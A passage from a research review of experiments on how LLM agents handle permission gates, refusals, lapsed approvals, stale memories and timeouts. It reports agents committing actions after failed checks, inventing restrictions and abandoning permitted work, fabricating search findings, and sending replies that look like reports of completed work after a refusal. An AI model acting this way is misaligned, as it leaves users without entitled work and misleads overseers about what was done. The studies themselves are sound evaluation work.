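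Qwen and Gemma published in only 2 of their 32 runs, and most of the rest ended in errors or reached the execution limit. They often failed even when the approval remained valid, so their runs provide almost no evidence about how they respond to a withdrawal.

### Recovery after a refusal

The eleven agents that switched to staging were following a fallback in their instructions, whereas the agents in the service study had to find a way forward themselves. Santos-Grueiro repeated those service tasks with a service that used a system called CommitGate to check permission at the moment of the write. Across the three conditions, each model had 42 runs in which it could still regain authority and finish the task, and 66 in which it should stop.

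GPT recovered in 30 of the 42 runs, Gemma in 27, Sonnet in 16 and Qwen in 9. Fable recovered in all 29 that it answered. These figures include runs in which a notice let the agent correct the problem before the service refused anything. Sonnet had made no unauthorized changes after a notice, but it left more than half of the recoverable tasks unfinished, which a count of violations alone would not have shown.

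In another set of tasks, agents built with LangChain updated support tickets, and the ticket service refused writes whose approval was no longer valid. Where the agent could still recover, Qwen tended to repeat the write without rereading the ticket, and it finished the task in three of five cases. Each of the other models reread the ticket first in five of six cases and finished the task in four or five. In a further 20 runs, the four larger models always reread the ticket first after a refusal, then made 19 authorized writes and no unauthorized ones.

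In one ticket task, the agent's own write, rather than an outside change, invalidated an approval. The agent had approval for two writes to version 7 of a ticket, and all five models requested both in a single message. The first write moved the ticket to version 8, so the approval for the second no longer applied and the service refused it. GPT and Gemma read the ticket again and completed the write under a new approval. Fable sent the write again and obtained a new approval. Sonnet read the ticket and stopped, while Qwen kept grouping its calls and never completed the second write. With only one task, we can't tell whether each model would respond the same way consistently.

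### Committing or aborting

The last study left the agent only two options, "safe_commit" and "abort". It used 54 synthetic tasks, each run once unchanged and four times with a problem such as an expired approval or a cancelled branch. Before the final decision, the model received the result of a check on whether the action was still valid.

| Model | Committed despite a failed check | Committed in the unchanged tasks |
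|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4 of 215 | 0 of 54 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 215 | 22 of 54 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 of 215 | 25 of 54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 207 of 215 | 54 of 54 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 8 of 128 | 26 of 33 |

Qwen committed almost every time, so the check had little effect on it. Sonnet and Gemma never committed after a failed check, but they also abandoned more than half of the harmless actions. Fable was best at distinguishing harmless actions from the others, though this result covers only the runs in which Anthropic's API returned a response.

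GPT abandoned every harmless action, so its low error count, four in 215, doesn't show good judgement. A program that always aborted would have made no errors. GPT said it wanted to check the facts again, which this study didn't allow. In the service study, where it could reread the record before writing, it had completed every unchanged task, so the two-option format probably explains much of its caution. Santos-Grueiro notes that the name "safe_commit" may also have influenced the models.

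## Experiments in which an agent obeys a restriction that does not apply

When an agent obeys a restriction that no longer applies, the gate's log doesn't show it, so researchers who want to measure this behavior have to know what the agent could have done and why it didn't. People learned about the Cursor assistants stuck in read-only mode only because users complained.

### Sixty days as a personal assistant

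In *OptionWorld*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had agents look after a simulated person's affairs for 60 days. They built eight worlds, for people such as a retired tenant and a caregiver returning to work. Each world contains 24 *targets* (192 in all), which are problems the agent has to discover and deal with before a deadline. For example, an insurer may list a premium as unpaid although the bank has a receipt for it. The agent never sees the list of targets. It can read and compare records, contact the people and offices involved, ask the user for approval, and carry out approved actions, all within daily limits.

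Five of the six systems began a new conversation each day but kept their notes, the conditions they had decided to watch for, and the feedback on earlier actions. A restriction that an agent had invented by mistake could therefore carry over into later conversations, and reviewers could trace it afterwards.

Five of the six systems were DeepSeek V4 Pro, Claude Fable 5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.6 and Qwen3.8-Max. The sixth, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, ran in separate software, Codex, so its results reflect the software as well as the model. Each system went through every world three times. Success rates ranged from 23.6% of targets for Grok to 61.6% for Astra.

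Zhang and colleagues saved the models' inputs in two of the three runs. For the five systems that shared the same software, the last input before the deadline still contained the key facts in 460 of 1,295 failures, so missing facts did not cause those failures.

### Restrictions that nobody had set

The three runs produced 2,096 failures. Zhang and colleagues set aside 160 that came only from genuine limits, such as a used-up quota, and gave each of the other 1,936 one main label. Language models proposed the labels, and people checked every one against the record of the run.

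The label "self-restriction" covers cases in which the agent waited or refused and explicitly based that choice on an unsupported condition or an overly broad reading of a real ban. This was the main problem in 366 failures (18.9%). Missing or unconnected information accounted for 30.2%, and failure to take or adjust an available action for 21.3%.

| System | Classified failures | Self-restrictions | Share of classified failures | Share of all 576 attempts |
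|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 325 | 97 | 29.8% | 16.8% |
| Fable | 367 | 86 | 23.4% | 14.9% |
| Grok | 373 | 83 | 22.3% | 14.4% |
| DeepSeek | 296 | 61 | 20.6% | 10.6% |
| Gemini | 364 | 34 | 9.3% | 5.9% |
| Astra | 211 | 5 | 2.4% | 0.9% |

Astra's figure is less certain than it looks, because the record didn't establish any main problem in 82 of its 211 failures. The label also applies only if the agent stated its reason, so an agent that held back because of a mistaken belief but never wrote the belief down would have fallen under another category.

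One of Qwen's failures shows how such a restriction can arise. On day 19, in the retired tenant's world, Qwen looked up the procedure for a rent review and found a reversible step it could take until day 26. It tried the step, and the system rejected the request with a vague message that the procedure didn't match the evidence. Qwen guessed that a record was missing, although nothing in the message called for another one, and saved a note to "retry after a companion entry". On day 24 it reported that it had not retried because no such entry had arrived.

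Qwen was able to retry, since in the same run it waited for a daily quota to reset on another matter and tried again the next day. The clarity of the obstacle may partly explain the difference. When an office returned a request and named the field to correct, the five systems sent an accepted follow-up in all 99 cases where there was time for one, and 91 of those targets succeeded.

The rent-review restriction had never been in force, whereas the release agent's freeze was real and then ended. A case involving Gemini is more like the freeze. On day 10 Gemini noticed that an inspection and a pickup overlapped and tried to ask about it, but the contact was unavailable. By day 15 it could have reached the people concerned, with a week left before the deadline, but it never tried again. Zhang and colleagues count this as a missed action rather than a self-restriction, so the 18.9% excludes at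 least some agents that kept acting as if an obstacle were there after it had gone.

The researchers later restarted this run from day 15 with a reminder to review unfinished work. With a general reminder, the agent took no timely action in any of three attempts. With a reminder that specifically mentioned retrying after a restriction is lifted, it took timely action in one of three attempts, making an inquiry on day 22. In that attempt, it carried out the solution on day 27, five days too late.

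### Repeating finished work

Some agents made the opposite error and treated a used authorization as still valid. Across the five systems, the simulator rejected agents 106 times for trying to repeat an operation it had already accepted and completed. These rejections involved 69 attempts at targets, 59 of them Gemini's. In one run, Gemini carried out an action on day 6, received confirmation on day 7, and used the same authorization again on days 7, 9 and 13.

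Unlike after a lost connection, the outcome was known in these cases, but the agent still didn't retire the task. The gate limited the harm to wasted calls. Forty of the 69 attempts counted as successes, so the success rate alone would have hidden most of the problem.

### The permission-note experiment

To see what a mistaken note does to an agent, Zhang and colleagues wrote some themselves and gave them to Qwen3-Max, a different model from the Qwen in the main study. They took one situation from each of six worlds. In every situation the agent was free to ask the people involved for clarification but could not commit the user to anything. The prompt contained the records and a note, presented as an earlier judgment, in one of three versions:

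- *Kept*: no contact is permitted, because approval for a commitment is still missing.
- *Reworded*: the same ban in slightly different words.
- *Corrected*: contact for clarification is permitted, but a commitment is not.

The false versions present a ban on commitments as a ban on questions, a mistake that agents in the main study also made. Each version ran ten times in each situation. In a second arrangement, the note and an instruction to wait for a receipt came before the records. The prompt then stated that the receipt had arrived and the wait was over.

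| Note | Accepted inquiries, note after the records | Accepted inquiries, note first and wait lifted |
|---|---|---|
| False, kept | 5 of 60 | 51 of 60 |
| False, reworded | 8 of 60 | 49 of 60 |
| Corrected | 60 of 60 | 60 of 60 |

In the first arrangement, the false note nearly stopped permitted inquiries. Ten of the 13 that occurred came from a single situation, about childcare funding. In the other five situations, the model made an inquiry in 3 of 100 runs. Rewording made little difference, so the correction must have worked because it told the model outright that it could make contact. Every condition included a note, so the experiment doesn't show how often Qwen3-Max would have inquired without one.

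The second arrangement restored most inquiries even though the false note was still in the prompt. It both changed the order of the material and lifted a wait, and either change could have been responsible. The model may also have read the end of the wait as the end of the ban. The result therefore doesn't establish that an update can override a mistaken belief without anyone correcting it.

Zhang and colleagues ran another 360 trials in which contact really was forbidden, and the model never tried to contact anyone about the matter. So correcting the false ban didn't lead the model to ignore real ones. These cases were easy, though, because the prompt stated the real ban explicitly and every version of the note agreed with it. No trial paired a real ban with a note that permitted contact, which would have tested whether the model follows an outdated permission.

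The experiment shows that supplying a false restriction in an agent's context can suppress a permitted action. The rent-review agent wrote its own false restriction, though, and the experiment doesn't measure how often agents do that or what prompts it. An agent might also trust its own notes more, or less, than a supplied one. Because each trial ended after one short interaction, an accepted inquiry doesn't show whether the agent would have finished the task.

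### Withdrawn rules and misleading notes

Stronger models seem to cope better when a user openly withdraws a rule. Zhu (2026), in *Dead text or binding clause?*, gave coding models a list of extra requirements, each for an empty helper function, and later withdrew one. Qwen3-8B still wrote the withdrawn function in about 1% of cases when the list had two requirements, and in 40% when it had eight. Qwen3-Max never wrote it, although it usually obeyed the false no-contact note when the note came after the records. This suggests that its difficulty with the note was with a wrong statement of the current rule rather than with rules that change, but the tasks differ too much to be sure.

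Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, studied when a model prefers an old note to current information. For example, a prompt might contain a calendar entry with the right meeting room and a stored note with the wrong one. Qwen3-8B never followed a plain outdated note. When they dated the note later than the calendar entry, the model's reliance on the note rose by an average of 56 percentage points, compared with 26 for Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model they tested. The larger model could read the dates correctly, which made it easier to mislead with a false one.

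### Noticing that a memory is out of date

Often nobody announces that a fact has changed. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, wrote 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier one obsolete without contradicting it. A user says they cycle to work every day and, months later, mentions a broken leg. Chao and colleagues buried the two remarks in conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens and put three questions to each model:

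- a direct one, such as whether the user still commutes by bicycle
- one that assumes the old fact, such as a request for a maintenance plan because the user rides every day
- an ordinary request that depends on the new fact, such as a commuting plan for the week

In half the scenarios, both remarks concern the same fact, such as where the user lives. In the other half, a change in one fact undermines another, as with the broken leg. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 55.2% of all questions correctly, and GPT-5.4 answered 15.7%.

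| Model and kind of change | Direct question | Question that assumes the old fact | Ordinary request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, same fact | 92% | 30% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, linked fact | 69% | 14% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4, same fact | 35% | 2% | 29% |
| GPT-5.4, linked fact | 9% | 2% | 17% |

Asking a planner about its current mode is a poor way to predict what it will do. Gemini usually recognized an outdated fact when asked about it directly, but went along with the same fact when a question assumed it was true. An engineer who asks the release agent "since production is frozen, what else can you test?" may get a list of tests, even if the agent has enough information to work out that the freeze is over.

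The scores probably understate how well these models would handle a gate, because a gate can send an explicit notice of a change, and Chao and colleagues deliberately excluded such notices.

Storing the new information wasn't enough either. LightMem, a memory system running on GPT-4o mini, retrieved the newer remark for 77.5% of the direct questions, but the model still got more than half of those questions wrong. When new information arrives, Chao and colleagues' own prototype, CUPMem, decides which old entries remain valid, rather than waiting for a question. It raised the same model's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%.

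*A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) reports a rerun of the direct questions with a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. The model scored 55.7% with the full history in its context, 72.1% with CUPMem and 75.4% with StateGraph, a system that tracks how facts depend on each other.

### Noticing that time has passed

An agent also has to judge when a reading is old enough to be worth repeating, since every check uses some of its budget.

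Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, compared models' decisions with people's. They wrote 1,864 conversations across 76 scenarios, from baggage rules to stock prices, in which an agent looks something up and the user later asks a question that depends on it. Each conversation had three versions, with a short, medium or long gap before the last question. At least five people judged whether the agent should call the tool again or answer from what it had. Cheng and colleagues kept the 3,016 cases where people clearly preferred one option.

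The score averages how often a model called the tool when people wanted it to and how often it refrained when people thought a call unnecessary. Guessing gives 50%. Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just over 55%, unsurprisingly, since nothing in the conversation showed how long the gap was. With a timestamp on every message, no model exceeded 65%. Most models called tools more often with timestamps, including when people saw no need. They also called tools more in longer conversations, as if message count measured elapsed time.

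These results date from 2025, and the models tested included OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which are now old. Even then, the problem could be partly corrected. Written rules with examples helped those two models considerably, and extra training produced large gains in small open models.

*Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer agents on a different task. A user books an appointment, such as a medical check-up, and the agent keeps notes on how to prepare, including an instruction to fast. One or four months after the appointment, the user returns and asks how to plan the evening. An agent that recommends fasting is passing on an expired restriction.

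The four models that showed their reasoning checked the clock in 105 of 112 such conversations. In a larger set of 346 responses, where these models had either checked the date or been given it, they almost always noted in their reasoning that the appointment had passed, but in 116 responses they still treated it as upcoming in their answer. DeepSeek V4 Flash did this in 58 of 87 responses, Qwen3.5-397B in 53 of 88, hy3 in 5 of 87, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in none of 84. Evidently, not all current models make this error, and one update to DeepSeek's model removed it on this test.

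When the prompt stated outright that the date had passed, the error disappeared in every model, falling from 73 cases to none across 123 matched pairs of responses. The models had trouble basing their advice on a comparison of two dates, even when they had made that comparison themselves.

Ordinary software can compare the current time with a restriction's expiry time for the planner. In *ChronoState*, Siavoshian and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to choose actions when caches expire, quotas reset or sessions go stale, and it reached 98.9% accuracy with the time in its prompt. They still consider ordinary code more reliable for simple checks like these. If an engineer freezes production until 15:00, the program around the planner can check the time and report at 15:00 that the freeze has ended.

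## Experiments on what agents do after a refusal

The release agent stopped proposing the deployment after one refusal because the gate's message cited the freeze. Other gates report only that a call did not run, and an agent may then repeat the call. Researchers have measured how often agents repeat refused calls, whether a better message helps, and what happens when the refusal is a mistake.

### Why a bare refusal can change so little

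A language-model planner chooses each action from the history in its context. Xu, Wen and Li (2026), in *Adapting the Interface, Not the Model*, write this as:

aₜ ~ π(· | C, x, o₀, a₀, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

Here aₜ is the next action, π is the model, *C* is the description of the tools and rules, and *x* is the task. Each *o* is an observation, such as the result of the previous action. A bare refusal adds only the proposed action and an observation such as "call not executed" to this history, and everything that made the action look right is still there.

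Suppose a bare refusal lowers the probability that the planner will propose a deployment from 90% to 75%. The planner will still propose it three times out of four. If the software always takes the model's most probable action, as it does in many experiments, the planner will propose the deployment every time as long as the probability stays above 50%.

Retrying can be reasonable after a message like "call not executed", since the cause could be a brief fault that has cleared. A stated reason, such as "the customer has not confirmed this exchange", can rule out such a fault and suggest what to do next.

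Agents sometimes repeat an action when nothing has refused it, so repetition alone doesn't show that an agent has misread a refusal. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) describes an agent that had to calculate an average profit from a file. It got the right answer early, then kept running identical code until it reached the ten-turn limit. The paper's models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old.

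### Refusals with and without a reason

*LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of refusal directly. Its gate enforces rules written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The tasks were 278 simulated customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Five Qwen models, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, did every task once with no gate, once with bare refusals, and once with refusals that named the broken rule and added a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm.

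The first figure in each table cell is for bare refusals, and the second is for refusals with a reason. A recovery is a refused action that the agent carried out after meeting the missing requirement.

| Model | Blocked calls | Different actions blocked | Recoveries | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 426 → 383 | 307 → 276 | 5 → 5 | 41.4% → 45.3% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 271 → 144 | 141 → 104 | 8 → 13 | 66.9% → 72.7% |
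| Qwen3.5-4B | 91 → 62 | 56 → 42 | 9 → 12 | 79.5% → 82.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88 → 57 | 57 → 46 | 9 → 8 | 80.9% → 83.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 107 → 73 | 59 → 58 | 3 → 10 | 75.9% → 71.2% |
| All | 983 → 719 | 620 → 526 | 34 → 48 | 68.9% → 70.9% |

Qwen3.5-2B made about 1.9 blocked attempts per action when refusals came without a reason and 1.4 when they included one. The smallest model made 1.4 in both cases, so reasons did not reduce its repeated attempts. Across all models, the agent's next attempt was the same call and was refused again after 30% of refusals without a reason and 22% of those with one.

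Only about half of the overall fall in blocked calls came from agents attempting each barred action fewer times. The rest came from agents proposing fewer different barred actions. The reason given for one refusal may have helped them avoid others, but chance may also have contributed, because the conversations could diverge before any refusal.

Recoveries rose from 5.5% to 9.1% of blocked actions, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.02). The effect of reasons on task completion is much less certain. Success rose by two percentage points, or 28 of 1,390 tasks (p ≈ 0.13). Only 14 more runs included a recovery, so recoveries can account for at most half of that gain. With no gate, the models completed 72.7% of tasks.

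The largest model succeeded less often when refusals came with reasons, but the reasons probably did not cause the drop. It completed 43 tasks only in the runs with bare refusals. For 35 of those tasks, no refusal occurred in the run with explained refusals, so the model never saw a reason.

Many refused calls could not have succeeded in any form. Of 1,613 policy refusals, 191 concerned actions that the agent had already completed and 153 concerned actions that the policy ruled out. Another 534 were calls to tools outside the agent's set, nearly all made by telecom agents trying to operate the customer's phone. In these cases, giving a reason for the refusal is most useful if it leads the agent to stop trying.

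For each of the 252 refusals caused by a wrong value, such as the wrong payment method for a refund, Sankar and colleagues later searched for a similar call that the policy allowed. In 88 cases, their program found such a call and proved that the policy allowed it, typically in two milliseconds. The agents never received these suggestions, so the effect on their behavior is unknown. Detailed refusals can steer agents toward unauthorized alternatives.

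LeanGuard's rules stayed the same throughout each task. Most refusals came from missing steps, missing consent or the wrong tool rather than lapsed permissions. In Santos-Grueiro's tasks, where permissions did lapse, recovery also varied greatly between models.

### Search tools that refuse

A more explicit message doesn't affect every model in the same way. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) gave agents 557 factual questions and a search tool covering 21 million Wikipedia passages. For some runs, they removed every passage that contained the answer. An ordinary search tool would still return its closest matches. Theirs could refuse instead, and the agents had no warning of this in the tool's description.

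After an explained refusal, agents using Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered that they didn't know on an average of 84% of unanswerable questions, up from 24%. Wrong answers fell from 65% to 11%. A system prompt instruction to answer "unknown" when they had no evidence raised the share of "don't know" answers only to 32%.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 mostly answered anyway. They admitted not knowing in 1.4% of cases with the ordinary tool and 3.2% with the refusals. The system-prompt instruction had a larger effect, raising that share to 17%. The models often didn't need the search, since they answered 39% of the questions correctly from memory.

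Search-R1, a smaller model trained to search and rewarded only for correct answers, almost never gave up. After refusals, it searched more and then answered. In 72% of its wrong answers, its reasoning described a finding it had never received.

Chandradevan and colleagues also varied the wording. The table shows how often two of the models responded that they did not know the answer on each of two question sets, Natural Questions (NQ) and HotpotQA.

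| Response to the search | Qwen3-8B, NQ | Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | Haiku 4.5, NQ | Haiku 4.5, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary results | 15% | 12% | 16% | 41% |
| Ordinary results with a low-confidence warning | 21% | 16% | 18% | 41% |
| Empty list | 86% | 97% | 25% | 72% |
| Bare refusal code | 83% | 96% | 25% | 74% |
| Refusal with an explanation | 91% | 97% | 34% | 80% |
| Explanation and a suggested next step | 95% | 99% | 70% | 92% |

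The suggested next step, to try a different query or answer "unknown", made the biggest difference to Haiku. It also saved Qwen3-8B calls compared with an explanation alone. Qwen3-8B averaged 1.4 searches per unanswerable HotpotQA question with the ordinary tool, 4.1 with only an explanation, and 1.7 with the suggestion added. An explanation can therefore lead to more attempts if it doesn't suggest what to do next. The researchers allowed at most eight searches per question, which limited how many an agent could waste.

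These refusals were nearly perfect because the researchers knew which questions had no answer in the index. Real detectors make mistakes. When Qwen3-8B was searching, a strict language-model judge triggered refusals on 61% and 71% of the unanswerable questions in the two sets, but also on 28% and 36% of the answerable ones. A model that obeys refusals loses the answer whenever an answerable question is refused.

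The failed searches in the study are only partly comparable to refusals by a permission gate. A failed search means that evidence is missing, and answering from memory doesn't break a rule. Sonnet and Opus might respond quite differently to a message that an action is forbidden.

### Detecting loops from outside the model

Software around the model can count repeated calls without relying on the model to notice them. In Life-Harness, a system built by Xu and colleagues, one of the four layers looks for repeated actions, movement back and forth between two states, retries of invalid calls, and a step budget that is nearly used up. When it finds one of these, it adds a reminder, a warning or a firmer instruction to the context. The budgets in their tests ranged from 15 steps for database questions to 200 for customer service.

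With the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct, removing this layer reduced the success rate in ALFWorld, a text-based household game, from 88% to about 12%. The rate fell from 90% to about 57% in telecom customer service, but only from 60% to 58% in airline customer service.

These differences can't all be attributed to loop detection, because the layer does other jobs too and Xu and colleagues didn't test the loop detector separately. In ALFWorld, the layer also tracks the places the agent has visited and the objects it has seen, suggests the next action, and can force the final move when time is short. In telecom, it flags details such as overdue bills.

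Larger models gained less from the complete system, which raised average success by 2.8 percentage points for GPT 5.5, 4.4 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 3.4 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers tested removing individual layers only with the small model, so it is unknown how much loop detection helps the larger ones.

### When the refusal is a mistake

An agent that accepts every refusal depends on the gate being right. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) measured both the benefit of a gate and the harm from a faulty one.

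The agents managed simulated projects in conversation with a user. Each project had up to 18 steps, such as selecting a vendor and placing an order. The user asked for steps out of order, cancelled one, and changed what others depended on. The agent had to carry out each eligible step once, and repeat a finished step only when the user explicitly ordered it. A project counted as a success only if the agent made no mistakes.

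The researchers compared four levels of influence:

- *Transcript*: the agent had only the conversation to work from.
- *Checklist*: it also saw an accurate list showing the status of each step.
- *Directive*: the software told it each turn what to do about the requested step, for example that the step was blocked or already done.
- *Enforcement*: it received the same directives, and a gate refused any action that conflicted with the recorded status.

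These are the success rates on projects with 15 steps, with 128 projects for each figure:

| Level | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B with reasoning | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 50% | 63% | 32% |
| Checklist | 59% | 88% | 36% |
| Directive | 87% | 95% | 75% |
| Enforcement | 98% | 93% | 97% |

An accurate record helped the models much less than a directive stating what the record meant for the current request, except when Qwen3-235B could reason first. With reasoning, adding the gate to the directives made no measurable difference. The high scores under enforcement are also weak evidence about the agents themselves, because a simple program that tried to carry out every request would have scored 99% behind the same gate.

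The gate worked from a record that a language model had compiled from the user's plan, and the record was sometimes wrong. Over 1,280 projects with Qwen3-235B behind the gate, the agent missed 68 steps it should have carried out. In 35 of these, the software had wrongly marked the step as blocked. The agent submitted the correct action anyway in 21 of the 35, and the gate refused it. The usual causes were a missing completion code and a cancelled step that the record still listed as a requirement.

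The agent caused the other 33 omissions. In 16, it submitted the wrong code or order number, and in 17, it declined to carry out an instruction it had just received from the software. In nine of those 17, it cited a nonexistent "project terminated" clause, much like the invented restrictions in OptionWorld.

Zhang and colleagues then deliberately corrupted the record by switching steps between done and not done and deleting some requirements. Success fell from 98% with no deliberate errors to 72%, 41% and 6% as the average number of errors per project rose to about 0.8, 1.9 and 6.5.

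How often an error caused a failure depended on its type. In projects with only one error, wrongly marking a step as done caused a failure in all 12 cases, wrongly marking a finished step as not done caused a failure in 7 of 14, and deleting a requirement caused a failure in none of 16.

At the two lower error rates, the agent missed 76 steps because of a wrong directive or refusal. In 56 of these cases, it obeyed the directive and never attempted the step, so the gate refused nothing. Counting only refusals would therefore have left out about three-quarters of the missed steps. The planner believed restrictions that shouldn't have applied because the authoritative record was wrong, so rereading that record would not have helped.

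The gate's log of completed actions was still intact, however. The researchers used this log to recalculate the gate's decisions, and recovered the correct decision at 409 of the 417 points where the corruption had changed it. They did this from saved logs and didn't run the agents again.

The timing of the gate's refusal report also affected what the agent told the user. At first, the gate reported a refusal only on the next turn, after the agent had replied. In 70 of 86 refusals with Qwen3.6-35B, the user saw a message that looked like a report of completed work. When the gate reported the refusal in the same turn, before the agent wrote its reply, none of 89 replies looked like such a report, and the success rate hardly changed.

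A gate can also misapply a correct record. After another model reworded the users' requests, the software still matched about 98% of them to the right step, but success under enforcement fell from 100% to 78% on the same 64 projects. On PM-Bench, which tests whether an agent recognizes when a planned task is due, a gate that enforced the software's judgement refused about 22 of Qwen3.6-35B's choices per run. About 17 of those choices were correct, and the agent did worse than it had with no help.

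Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, found similarly uneven quality among hand-written rules. They added four checks to the airline tasks in τ²-bench, and GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. In an audit of individual checks, the cancellation check was right in all 161 of its refusals, but the baggage check was right in only 2 of 42. The other 40 calls it refused were part of the benchmark's correct solutions.

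Some agents got stuck even after a correct refusal. On one airline task, the agent kept getting the same refusal and failed all five attempts. Every refusal in this study included a reason, so giving a reason doesn't guarantee recovery. Reddy and colleagues didn't compare these messages with bare refusals, so they can't tell how much of the improvement came from the explanations rather than the blocking.

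### What repeated refusals cost

Repetition uses up an action budget if refused calls count towards it. Suppose the release agent's task leads it to propose eight different barred actions within its 40 calls. At the rates for Qwen3.5-2B, the cost would be:

- with bare refusals, 8 × 1.9 ≈ 15 calls, which leaves 25 for everything else
- with reasons, 8 × 1.4 ≈ 11 calls, which leaves 29

Giving reasons for refusals saves four calls, a tenth of the budget. An agent that never repeated a refused action would still need eight calls to discover the eight restrictions, so better refusals can save at most seven of the 15 calls. To save the other eight, the agent has to know about the restrictions before it proposes any action.

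These averages come from one small model doing customer-service tasks. They also don't show how the attempts are distributed across actions, which determines whether a limit on refusals would help. For example, 15 refusals across eight actions could mean that seven were refused twice and one once, or that seven were refused once and one eight times.

### Stopping after three refusals

Suppose the software stops the agent after three refusals in a row, and any allowed call resets the count. The effect depends on why the refusals are happening:

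| What happens | Refused calls without the limit | Refused calls with the limit | Result of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent tries seven barred actions twice and one once, with allowed calls between different actions | 15 | 15 | None |
| It proposes the deployment at every call from 14 on, and the freeze never ends | 27 | 3 | Saves 24 calls |
| It does the same, but the freeze ends at call 25 | 11 | 3 | Prevents a release that would have succeeded at call 25 |
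| It tries three different barred actions in a row, once each | 3 | 3 | Stops an agent that hasn't repeated anything |

The limit is good at ending long loops, but it does nothing about scattered refusals, which cause most of the waste in the first row. Counting refusals separately for each action would fix the last row but not the third, because three refusals don't show whether a restriction will last. In that case, it would be better to bar only the deployment for a while and let the agent continue with other work, provided that it is notified when the freeze ends.

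A faulty gate can also trigger the limit. The mistakes described above weren't random. A gate with a wrong entry in its record refuses the same permitted action every time, so an agent that correctly keeps trying reaches the limit in three calls. If the gate instead refused one permitted call in twenty at random, three mistaken refusals in a row would occur in only about 0.5% of 40-call tasks. A timeout shouldn't count towards the limit as a refusal does, because the action may have taken effect.

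Claude Code has a limit of this kind in auto mode, its automatic review mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) says the software blocks risky actions while the agent looks for another route. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says that Claude Code eventually asks the user if the agent keeps proposing blocked actions, and warns that the review sometimes blocks harmless ones.

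A third-party guide, *Claude Code Auto Mode*, puts the limit at three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Another, Arantic's *auto mode*, adds that any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks and that users can't change either number. The guides differ on whether the user's approval also resets the session total. Under these rules, the 15 scattered refusals in the first row of the table would not trigger either limit.

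Refusals are fairly common in practice. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, one customer's team found at least one refusal in roughly 10% of its session transcripts since mid-May 2026. That figure comes from a single team in a vendor's case study, and it doesn't measure how many refusals were mistaken or how often the agent tried again.

A mistaken limit disrupts the work much less when the agent can ask the user, who can approve the action and let it continue. According to both guides, Claude Code ends the session when there is no user to ask. An unattended release agent would therefore stop after three mistaken refusals in a row, however much of its budget remained.

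## Experiments on retrying an action whose outcome is unknown

Retrying an action after a timeout may perform it twice, because a timeout means only that no answer arrived in time. An agent that repeats a refused action wastes calls but doesn't duplicate the action, since the gate never carried it out.

### One payment, three possible histories

Suppose an agent charges a customer $80 and the connection drops after 30 seconds. The number of charges that result depends on what happened at the other end and on what the agent does next:

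| What happened | What a lookup shows seconds later | No retry | Retry without a key | Both attempts carry the same idempotency key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The service never received the request | No charge | 0 charges | 1 charge | 1 charge |
| The service charged the customer, but the reply got lost | The charge, if the lookup is up to date | 1 charge | 2 charges | 1 charge |
| The service is still processing the request | No charge | 1 charge | 2 charges | 1 charge |

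The last column assumes that the service honours the key. Without a key, an agent that checks once, finds no charge and retries will be right if the request never arrived. But the customer will pay twice if the service is still processing the request, or if the charge is complete but the lookup reads from an out-of-date copy.

Li (2026) proves in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that looking more often doesn't remove the problem. If an agent always finishes the task within *T* minutes when the request never arrived, it must resend the request within those *T* minutes. Suppose instead that the original request is still in progress and completes more than *T* + *L* minutes after the timeout, where *L* is how far lookups lag behind. Until the agent retries, every lookup gives the same result as if the request had never arrived. The agent therefore retries here too, and the original request then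 completes as well.

Waiting solves this if the service guarantees that a request completes within some known time or not at all. If that limit is two minutes and lookup results can be up to three minutes out of date, the agent can check five minutes after sending the request and trust what it finds. Li notes that few services publish such a limit.

### Duplicates in LIMBO

Li built LIMBO to measure how agents cope, using six simulated services for billing, email, support tickets, social media posts, a database and software deployment. The agents did routine jobs, such as charging customers for an invoice and then notifying the finance team, while LIMBO injected a chosen fault into a chosen action. A ledger hidden from the agents recorded every effect that occurred, and Li graded each run from the ledger and the final state of the services. A double charge counted as a duplicate even if the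 agent later refunded it.

Li used a factorial design, testing combinations of the model, the agent program around it, the services' rules and the way of handling errors. Li compared runs with the same task and the same fault, so differences in the results could be traced to these factors. The 25,930 runs used nine models but didn't cover every possible combination.

When a reply got lost after the action had taken effect, the six strongest models produced a duplicate in 0.5% of runs, because they nearly always checked whether the action had taken effect before retrying. Two weaker models produced duplicates in 18% of runs. When the request was still in progress, checking first didn't help, and the six strongest models produced duplicates in 56% of runs, from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7. In one of these runs, Claude Opus 5.5 published a post on LinkedIn and got a timeout. It checked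 the list of posts, found nothing, published again and reported the task complete. The original request went through 90 seconds after the agent sent it.

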